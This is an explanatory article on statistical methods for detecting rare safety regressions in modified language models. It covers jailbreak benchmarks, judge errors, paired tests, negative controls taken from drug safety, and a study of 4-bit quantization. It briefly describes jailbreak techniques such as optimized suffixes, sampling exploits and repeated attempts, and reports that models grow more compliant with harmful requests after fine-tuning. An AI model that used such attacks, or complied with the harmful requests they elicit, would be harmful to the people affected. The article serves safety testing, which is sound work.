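# Statistical methods for detecting rare safety regressions across many modified AI models

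## Many modified models, many tests and few harmful responses

Developers train most widely used language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Other people then adapt these models to new tasks, compress them to run on cheaper hardware or combine them with other models, and any of these changes can weaken the refusals. A safety regression is a true increase in a model's rate of harmful responses caused by such a change. Regressions are hard to detect when harmful responses are rare, because a modified model can look worse than its predecessor by chance. This happens more often as testers compare more models and more kinds of harm. Several of the statistical methods for finding regressions come from the work of drug regulators, who face a similar problem when they search for rare side effects.

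### How one model becomes hundreds

The original model is the model before anyone changes it, and a modification is any change that produces a new version. The most familiar modification is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary, harmless data such as general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. This share also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, by a median of 5 points and in one case by 26.

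Quantization stores a model's learned weights at lower precision. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, which cuts the model's size to about a quarter. Third parties often make these copies with a single command. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization can improve or worsen safety. One small model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10.3 percentage points after 4-bit quantization. Another model continued harmful replies more often than its original did when the tester supplied the first words.

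Merging combines the weights of several models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending two chat models with their base models at mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on a toxicity test fell as the base model's share grew. Each mixing weight produces a separate version to test. Editing changes selected weights directly. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. A new system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, also counts as a modification. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model gave harmless responses to 95.7% of risky requests about disordered eating without a system prompt, and to 99.4% with the one used on Anthropic's consumer site.

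Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, cites a count of 3,265,679 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, 441,895 of them tagged for text generation, and notes that most open language models derive from other models, often with incomplete documentation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) starts from the situation of a company that wants to reuse such a model and must decide whether to deploy, block or repair it without knowing exactly how its supplier made it. The developer who fine-tuned the model knows more, and *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, calls that developer the party best placed to measure the damage. But a developer with forty candidate versions still has to test each one.

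Each modified version of a model needs its own safety test, because a version can become less safe without any drop in general quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and quantization format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Running safety tests only on versions whose quality had dropped would have missed all nine. Each version usually needs several tests, because a model can get worse at handling one kind of harm and stay the same on the rest. Anthropic's test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, and its testers ran it on 39 models, giving 468 pairs of model and hazard. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between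 AI Safety and AI Security*, the wider AILuminate family has covered 109 models. In each case, the results form a grid of versions by harm categories.

### How a jailbreak benchmark works

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or framing a request so that a model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break a jailbreak test into steps. The tester starts with a set of plainly harmful requests, called base prompts. An attack rewrites each prompt, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text, though the tester can also send the prompts unaltered as a baseline. The model responds, and a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, labels each response harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a response the judge labels harmful.

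The attack success rate describes one set of prompts on one occasion. A developer wants to know the harmful response rate, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful response to a prompt drawn from a stated population. The attack success rate estimates this probability. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. The two survival rates differ, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about future patients, so it needs a statistical argument.

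The measured rate of harmful responses depends on how many responses a benchmark samples per prompt. Some benchmarks take one, while others sample many and count a success if any is harmful. A prompt that elicits a harmful response 1% of the time on a single try does so at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Rates computed in these two ways are not comparable, even for the same model.

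The judge matters as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged harmful requests to a model several times each. A check that looked only for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, a model acting as judge put it at 50%, and an informal manual review at 42%. Rare harms make judge errors worse, as a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows:

expected attack success rate = (share of harmful responses the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless responses it mislabels × (1 − true rate))

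If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and mislabels only 1% of harmless ones would be expected to label about 1.9% of all responses harmful (0.9% + 0.99%). More than half of those would actually be harmless. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false positive rates because these errors directly raise the measured jailbreak success rate.

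True rates of harmful responses near 1% are common in models that nobody is attacking. For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, the harmless rate fell short of 100% by 0.1 percentage points for child safety, 0.7 for suicide and self-harm, and 4.3 for disordered eating. Cao and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B complied with two of 288 harmful requests (0.7%). A jump from 0.7% to 50% would be obvious without statistics, but detecting a rise to 2% requires them.

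### The statistical terms

*Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that a model gave toxic responses to 10 of 500 prompts at 2-bit quantization, 12 at 4-bit and 11 at 8-bit.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed, in this case that all three versions have the same rate, perhaps 2.2%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value for the largest gap here, 12 against 10, is about 0.33, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in three.

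A one-sided test looks for a change in only one direction, which for safety regressions is a rise in harmful responses. At the usual 5% threshold, the test flags a rise when the p-value is below 0.05. If the original model gives 5 harmful responses in 500, a modified model is flagged if it gives 12 in 500 (p = 0.043) but not if it gives 11 (p = 0.065).

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For 10 toxic responses in 500, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. *Attestable Audits* suggests that heavy quantization may have minimal effect on toxicity. The counts are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with a 2-bit model whose true rate is 1.5 points above the 8-bit model's, so they are weak evidence either way.

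A false positive is a flag where nothing has changed, and a test at the 5% significance level produces one in about 5 of every 100 unchanged comparisons. A false negative is a true regression that the test misses. If the rate of harmful responses rises from 1% to 3% and each model answers 500 prompts, the test misses the increase about 27 times in 100.

### Why drug safety met the problem first

Trials before a drug's approval are usually too small to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in ten thousand, so regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers once the drug is on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in its white paper *Data Mining at FDA* that it received about two million reports a year for all the products it regulates, and that its drug database held more than seven million reports by spring 2014. Even so many reports are spread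 thinly across the possible pairs of drug and adverse event. Two thousand drugs and five thousand kinds of event, to take round numbers, make ten million pairs. If each report named one drug and one event, there would be less than one report per pair on average, and most pairs would have very few or none because common drugs and common complaints take up most of the reports.

Chance is most misleading for drug-event pairs with few reports. In the FDA's data, a single report can be 10,000 times the number expected if the drug and event were unrelated, and the agency's routine method pulls such extreme ratios back towards 1 before anyone acts on them. A pair that still stands out is called a signal in drug safety, and a model tester would call it a flag. A statistical rule has picked it out for further study, but nobody has yet shown that the drug causes the event. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja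 (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, point out that anyone with access to a public database can quickly run hundreds of comparisons and publish the ones that look significant. They traced 56 newly published signals for 24 drugs and found no later study that had confirmed any of them.

Model testing differs from this in two ways that affect which methods carry over. The first is that a tester can question a model at will and knows the number of trials. Drug regulators know how many people reported a reaction and not how many took the drug, which is the first limitation that Loke and colleagues discuss, and they cannot give the drug to another ten thousand patients to check. A model tester with a doubtful result can send another ten thousand prompts. (Methods built for reports without a denominator, known as disproportionality analysis, are for that reason less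 necessary for models than for drugs.)

The other difference from drug testing is that users may deliberately try to make a model respond harmfully. The average rate of harmful responses over a fixed set of prompts can therefore understate the rate a determined user would achieve. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful prompts, but under simple jailbreak templates the increases for some steered behaviours often exceeded 30 points.

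### An invented example

In this invented example, an auditor tests 200 modifications of one original model on 10 harm categories, with 500 prompts per category and one response to each prompt. That makes 2,000 pairs of modification and harm category, and a million responses. The original model answers the same prompts, and a judge correctly labels every response as harmful or harmless. The original model's harmful response rate is 1% in every category, or about 5 harmful responses per 500. The modification raises the true rate to 3%, or about 15 per 500, in 40 of the 2,000 pairs and leaves it unchanged in the other 1,960.

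The auditor does not know which pairs are which and runs a one-sided 5% test on every pair. The calculation below uses the normal approximation, which treats the difference between two observed rates as following a bell curve, and assumes that the two sets of 500 responses are independent. The approximation is rough with counts this small, but close enough to show the size of the problem.

By construction, the test has a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged pair, so it should flag about 98 of the 1,960 unchanged pairs. For a pair with a true regression, the observed difference averages 2 percentage points. The two samples together have a harmful response rate of about 2%, so the standard error of the difference under the null hypothesis is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or 0.89 points. The test flags differences above 1.645 standard errors, or 1.46 points. Observed differences have a standard deviation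 of 0.88 points around their average of 2, so about 73% of them exceed 1.46. This 73% is the test's power, the probability that it flags a regression of this size, so it should flag about 29 of the 40 true regressions.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate truly rose from 1% to 3% | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| Nothing changed | 98 | 1,862 | 1,960 |
| Total | 127 | 1,873 | 2,000 |

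Of the 127 flags, 98 are false, or about three in four. The test has the promised 5% false positive rate, but unchanged pairs outnumber true regressions by 49 to 1, so a small share of the unchanged pairs is more than a large share of the true regressions. If no modification had changed anything, the auditor would still have expected 100 flags, so the auditor can learn little from the total alone about whether there is a problem. If the auditor tests the original model only once and reuses its 500 responses for all 200 comparisons in a category, the false flags also cluster. When the original happens to give 2 harmful responses instead of 5, many harmless modifications look worse than it at the same time.

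A modification that changed nothing in any of the 10 categories still has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of receiving at least one flag. An auditor who rejected every flagged modification would therefore reject about 40% of the harmless ones. The auditor would also miss 11 of the 40 true regressions, except where a false flag in another category led to the same modification being rejected.

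## When a modified model is less safe, and when it only answers differently

A safety regression is a difference between two harmful response rates. To state such a rate exactly, a tester has to fix a population of prompts, a definition of a harmful response, and the conditions under which the models run, such as the system prompt, the number of attempts per prompt and the limit on response length. Call the original model's rate p₀ and the modified model's rate p₁. The modification has caused a safety regression if

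p₁ − p₀ > 0

In the invented example, p₀ was 1% in all 2,000 pairs, and p₁ was 3% in 40 of them. A real tester sees only labelled responses, not p₀ or p₁, and the labels can change even when p₀ and p₁ are equal.

The most common difference is a changed answer to one prompt. Most models choose their words partly at random, so if a model responds harmfully to a prompt 20% of the time, exactly one of two responses will be harmful 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). When a modified model complies with a request that the original refused, this shows that it can comply, which may matter in itself, but not that it complies more often than the original.

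Labels can also change because the judge changed. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave model judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of one judge's verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same judge was rerun. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was at least as consistent under harmless rewording as under reruns, but its verdicts also shifted when the policy became lenient. So a tester who tightens the judge's instructions after testing the original model will probably see an apparent regression in every modification. Testers can avoid this by keeping the original model's responses and running the current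 judge on both those and the modified models' responses.

The test can also change. Adding new prompts, allowing more attempts or raising the length limit changes the population or the conditions, so the new rate no longer estimates the same quantity as the old one.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail to meet at least one of two conditions. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must describe the same thing, because a claim about which model is safer concerns those probabilities and not the observed rates. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would violate this condition, however many patients took part. The second is that each attack success rate must be a valid measurement of its probability,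 which means that the prompts represent the stated population and the judge's labels match the stated definition of harm. If both conditions hold, the two rates can support a claim about safety, subject to sampling error. A larger sample reduces that error but does not fix a failure of either condition.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison involves two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model. GCG adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, while generation exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples words. A published study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation. But its researchers judged a single response per prompt for GCG, while for generation exploitation they drew 392 responses per prompt and judged the one that a scoring model rated highest. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the sampling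 experiment on two Llama 2 models. With one response per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. With the best of 49 responses, it rose as the settings became more random.

This can also happen between an original model and its modification. Suppose model A always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while model B responds harmfully to every prompt 1% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, both have a harmful response rate of 1%. With 49 attempts per prompt, the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response is still 1% for A but is expected to be 39% for B (1 − 0.99⁴⁹). A change from A to B is therefore a regression if the tester is concerned with attackers who keep trying, but not if the tester is concerned with people who ask once. Either concern is reasonable, but the tester has to choose between them before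 comparing the models.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mislabel a harmless response. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses at random, an attack that makes 392 attempts will appear to succeed 98% of the time against a model that never responds harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares attacks, including one that tries many variants of a prompt. That attack had the highest success rate according to the judge's labels, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

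A safety test can be invalid because some of its prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another jailbreak study and found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break the company policy the prompts were meant to test, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If a fine-tuned model complies with more prompts of this kind than its original, it may only have become less cautious about harmless requests.

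Running both models through one pipeline, with the same prompts, settings and judge, deals with coherence, but the judge can still make different mistakes on each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both respond harmfully 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. It catches 76% of the harmful responses from one system and mislabels 16% of the harmless ones, but catches 90% and mislabels 30% for the other. The expected attack success rates are then 46% and 60%. Because equal accuracy is not enough, they recommend that testers report a judge's errors separately for each model.

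### What judge errors do to a rate of 1%

Judge errors matter more when harms are rare, for the reason given in the previous section. The table applies that section's judge-error formula to the invented example. The last column gives the chance that the auditor's one-sided 5% test flags a true rise from 1% to 3%, with 500 prompts per model and the same normal approximation as before.

| Judge (invented example) | Measured rate if the true rate is 1% | Measured rate if the true rate is 3% | Chance of a flag |
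|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1.0% | 3.0% | 73% |
| Catches 90% of harmful responses, mislabels 1% of harmless ones | 1.9% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Catches 90% of harmful responses, mislabels 5% of harmless ones | 5.9% | 7.6% | 28% |

If a judge mislabels 5% of harmless responses, about 85% of the original model's responses that it labels harmful are actually harmless, and the auditor misses nearly three quarters of the true regressions. Such a judge would still look acceptable in most validation studies because it is right about 95% of the time.

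If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the result for a failure rate in this way:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false positive rate)

For the last judge in the table, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a smaller J magnifies the effect of any error in the numerator.

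In practice the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled, and rare harms require a great many labels. If people check 200 harmless responses and find that the judge mislabelled 10, the estimated false positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. The corrected harmful response rate would be 3.9% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end. To estimate a true harmful response rate of 1% to within half a point, the tester would need roughly 10,000 human-labelled harmless responses. Having people read every response that the judge labels harmful often takes less work. In this example, they would read about 29 of the original model's 500 responses. This removes the false positives, so the only remaining errors are the harmful responses that the judge missed.

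Comparing two models is easier than estimating one model's rate if the judge makes the same errors on both. The false positives then cancel, and the measured difference is J times the true one, here 1.7 points instead of 2. The correction would restore it to 2. But suppose both models have a true rate of 1%, and the judge mislabels 1% of the original's harmless responses and 3% of the modified model's. The measured rates are then 1.9% and 3.9%. The auditor sees a rise of 2 points, as large as the true regressions in the invented example, although the models are equally safe. More prompts would lower the p-value without removing this error.

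In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the effect of correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers to exam questions as right or wrong, so the true scores were known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected labels put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and the shared correction enlarged the error. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model put the two almost level, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

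A fourth method, PPI++, did best. It starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. In biology it got the sign of the difference right but estimated its size at about 15 points, and the interval still excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a warning, but a small one does not guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. In mathematics the two models were almost equal and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 9 points.

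A judge probably treats a 4-bit copy and its original much more alike than it treats Gemma and Qwen, which are unrelated models. But fine-tuning can change a model's style considerably, and judges respond to style. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful prompts and 58% of another's. People labelled only the responses that a different judge had already scored as harmful, so these figures cover only difficult cases and can't be used to estimate how often judges are wrong overall. They are still evidence that errors differ between models.

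### Counting only the labels that changed

When both models answer the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Most labels will be the same for both models, and those prompts do not help to decide which model has the higher rate. Let b be the number of prompts that went from harmless to harmful after the modification, and c the number that went from harmful to harmless. With n prompts in total:

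shift = (b − c) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

The shift estimates p₁ − p₀. Churn measures how many labels changed in either direction, so it can be large even when the shift is zero.

McNemar's test checks whether b is larger than c by more than chance would explain. If the two models have the same rate of harmful responses, each changed label is equally likely to have gone either way, so the b + c changes behave like tosses of a fair coin. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. In an example from the previous section, the original model gave 5 harmful responses to 500 prompts and the modified model gave 12. If four of the original's five harmful prompts stayed harmful, then b is 8, c is 1, and the p-value is 0.02. If none of the five stayed harmful, then b is 12, c is 5, and the p-value is 0.07. The unpaired test gave 0.043 in both cases because it uses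 only the totals.

This exact version of the test never exceeds its stated false positive rate, but with few changed labels it is too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours a variant called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the example with 12 and 5, that lowers the p-value from 0.07 to 0.048. The mid-p test can exceed the stated rate slightly, so a tester should choose between the two before seeing the counts. (Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed, by an amount that depends on churn.)

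### A study of 4-bit quantization with a null

Kaya's November 2026 study applies most of these ideas to quantization. It compares quantized copies of three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their 16-bit originals. Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

Each model was tested in two settings. In the forced start, it received one of 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant reply, and had to continue from there. In the free start, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. Each model always picked the most probable next token, so running the same weights twice gave identical text. A judge model labelled each reply by whether it did what the request asked.

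Kaya first measured how much the labels change when the model is essentially the same, using the 8-bit copies as the null modification. These copies assign almost exactly the same probabilities to reference text as the originals, yet under a forced start only 8% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B, 35% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B matched the original word for word. The label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, respectively. The corresponding shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Kaya attributes the label changes to many of these replies being close to the line between complying and refusing. A tiny disturbance changes an early word, and the rest of the reply may then either comply or refuse.

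At 4 bits, churn (the share of labels that changed) roughly doubled in all three models, but it poorly predicted which models' rates of harmful replies had shifted. Under a forced start, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B had similar churn, at 18.5% and 18.0%. Llama's rate of harmful replies shifted by 0.0 points, while Qwen's rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, a shift of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Of Qwen's 101 changed labels, 68 went towards harm and 33 away from it (p = 0.002 after correction for testing three models).

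In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B showed a large shift in the opposite direction. The original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a change of −10.3 points (−14.0 to −6.2). Thirteen labels moved towards compliance and 54 moved away from it. The copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a comparison Kaya had not registered, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift in this setting, so whether 4-bit quantization makes a model less safe depends on the model and on the population of prompts.

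Kaya also checked the judge against human labels in the forced start, and by those labels Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points, three times the judge's figure. Kaya had capped replies at 128 tokens, which cut many off just as the model began to comply. The human labels usually counted these replies as harmful, while the judge tended to count them only if the harmful content itself appeared. The direction of the shift is much better supported than its size. Kaya, the only annotator, labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's label had changed, and found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original's harmful in 9. That difference accounts for only about 4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 are estimated from 50 pairs used to represent the remaining 461 prompts, and the confidence interval for the whole shift runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points.

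Rounding to 4 bits adds a small error to every weight. In the last part of the study, Kaya tested whether any error of the same size would have had the same effect. Kaya built versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with other errors of equal size: the real error with its sign reversed, three random reshufflings of it, and three sets of random noise. Two more versions had half and twice the real error.

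| Version | Shift for Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Shift for Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

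The random errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero, and the shift from the real error grew with the error's size and changed sign when Kaya reversed the error. Kaya concludes that each shift comes from the particular rounding error in that copy, not from a general response to any disturbance. Consistent with this, other 4-bit methods did not reliably reproduce the shifts. AWQ reproduced the one in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and the popular Q4_K_M format reproduced neither. Nothing that Kaya measured, including the number of bits and the loss of general quality, predicted which copies would shift. For the three small models and one set of tools in the study, testing one 4-bit copy therefore gives little information about another.

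### Negative controls in drug studies

Drug researchers use a method much like the 8-bit null. They often work from insurance claims or medical records, where people who take a drug differ from those who do not, so a drug can appear to cause an unrelated illness. Ordinary p-values account for chance but not for this bias. To measure the bias, researchers run the same analysis on negative controls, which are drug-illness pairs they have good reason to think are unrelated.

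Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, repeated published studies of two suspected side effects, liver injury from the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and stomach bleeding from the antidepressant sertraline. They then looked for drugs that do not cause either condition. A drug qualified if its official US label did not mention the condition, a standard reference book did not list the drug as a cause, and a literature search found no study showing that it was. There was enough data for 34 such drugs in the liver study and 46 in the bleeding study. At the usual 5% threshold, about two in each group should have looked significant by chance, but 17 (50%) did in the liver study and 33 (72%) did in the bleeding study. A second study design also gave 33 for bleeding.

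The results for the negative controls show how large an effect the method tends to find when there is none. Schuemie and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to them, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and used it in place of the assumption that the bias is zero. For a new drug with an estimated effect y (the logarithm of the relative risk) and standard error s, the one-sided calibrated p-value for a harmful effect is

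p = 1 − Φ((y − μ) / √(τ² + s²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting μ and τ to zero gives the ordinary p-value. With the calibrated version, about 5% of the negative controls came out significant, as they should. The researchers then applied the method to effects reported in the medical literature, and estimated that at least 54% of those with p below 0.05 would no longer be significant.

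Calibration matters less when a study has little bias. *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis* compared two bone drugs across several databases. Between 91% and 96% of the intervals for its negative controls included the correct answer of no effect, close to the intended 95%, and calibration barely changed its p-values. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) points out that calibration depends on the biases following a normal distribution whose mean and spread the researcher can estimate correctly.

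### Whether any modification is known to change nothing

Kaya did not calibrate p-values in this way, but we can do so roughly from the figures for the random errors. For Llama-3.2-3B, the shifts from the six random errors averaged −1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The 4-bit copy's shift of −10.3 is 1.8 standard deviations below that average, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. McNemar's test gave a p-value below one in a million. For Qwen2.5-3B, the random errors varied less, and the calibrated p-value stays below 0.01. Six controls are too few to estimate the spread well. A single normal distribution also may not describe them, because in Llama-3.2-3B the reshuffled errors mostly lowered compliance while the random noise mostly raised it.

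McNemar's test checks whether this copy of Llama-3.2-3B complies at a different rate from its original, and it almost certainly does. The calibrated p-value is used to judge whether the difference is unusual among random disturbances of the same size, which is much less clear. McNemar's test is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to deploy the copy, since a change in compliance matters to it whatever the cause, but a researcher who wants to know what quantization does to refusals needs the calibrated p-value.

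Random disturbances are also not negative controls in the drug researchers' sense. Isoniazid studies can use drugs with no known effect on the liver, so any effect they find for those drugs must be an error of the method. Nobody has a similar reason to think that random noise in a model's weights leaves its refusals unchanged. For three of the six random versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the confidence interval for the shift excluded zero. These versions may really have become more or less compliant. If so, a tester who treated them as nulls would count real changes as noise and could miss a regression of the same size.

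The 8-bit copy is a better candidate for a null because its weights change so little, but the case for treating it as one still rests on test results, not prior knowledge. A second 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, made with different software, was 2.8 points less compliant than its original (p = 0.027, or 0.11 after correction). For fine-tuning, it is hard to name any candidate. Even training on harmless data often raised compliance with harmful requests in the study by Cao and colleagues.

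Testers can create a true null for the testing process by putting the original model through the whole test twice and treating the second run as a modification. Both runs have the same harmful response rate by construction, so any significant shift comes from chance or from a fault in the process, such as an updated judge. The comparison measures noise only if the model samples its words at random. With random sampling, Kaya found that two runs of the same original weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. That is nearly as many as the original and the 4-bit copy disagreed on, which was 18.1% and 19.4%.

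A null comparison can also test the judge. If people confirm that a set of responses from each model is harmless, the true harmful response rate in both sets is zero, so any difference between the shares the judge labels harmful is judge error.

Drug researchers also check whether their method can detect a known increase in risk. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared 17 depression treatments, using 52 negative controls such as ingrown toenails. They then created positive controls by adding simulated cases to the records so that the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high, and checked whether their method recovered those figures. A model tester can do the same by replacing a known share of the original model's harmless responses, say 2%, with confirmed harmful ones. If the measured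 rise is well short of 2 percentage points, the judge is missing harmful responses of that kind.

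## How many prompts it takes to see a rare harm

### When no harmful response appears

Suppose a modified model answers 300 harmful prompts and gives no harmful response. The observed rate is zero, but the harmful response rate may not be. If that rate is p and the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful response in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

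(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3 / n

This result is called the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 trials with no harmful response, and 0.6% after the 500 such trials in the invented example. A tester needs about 30,000 prompts without a harmful response to show that a rate is below one in 10,000.

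A model whose true rate of harmful responses is 1% has a 4.9% chance of giving none on a 300-prompt test. If an auditor tested 200 modified models that all had this rate, about ten would give no harmful responses.

The rule also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound becomes 3 / (0.9 × n), or 1.1% for 300 prompts. If harmful responses appear, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

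### Confidence intervals near zero

The usual textbook interval for a rate, called the normal or Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. It also estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which makes it unreliable near zero. With no harmful responses, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The table compares the Wald interval with two better intervals for a test of 500 prompts.

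| Harmful responses in 500 | Normal 95% interval | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.74% | 0% to 0.76% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.01% to 1.11% | 0.04% to 1.12% |
| 5 | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0.33% to 2.32% | 0.43% to 2.32% |

When the true rate of harmful responses is 1%, the 95% normal interval from 500 prompts contains it only 87% of the time. When the interval misses, it nearly always lies entirely below 1%, which makes the model look safer than it is. When the true rate is 0.1%, 61% of 500-prompt tests produce no harmful responses, and the normal interval in those tests contains only zero.

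The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the harm rate that would produce the observed count or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate that would produce the observed count or more 2.5% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, slightly below the table's 0.74%, because it puts the whole 5% on one side. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be a little wide.

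The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates a separate standard error for each candidate rate. It includes a candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of that candidate's standard errors from it. On average, the interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time, though coverage can be somewhat lower at particular rates near zero. The exact interval is probably better for a tester who must not understate a risk.

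### How many prompts a comparison needs

An interval for one model does not show whether a modification made it worse. For a comparison, the tester chooses the smallest regression worth detecting, a false positive rate and the power, and then calculates the number of prompts. If both models answer n separate prompts, the standard formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

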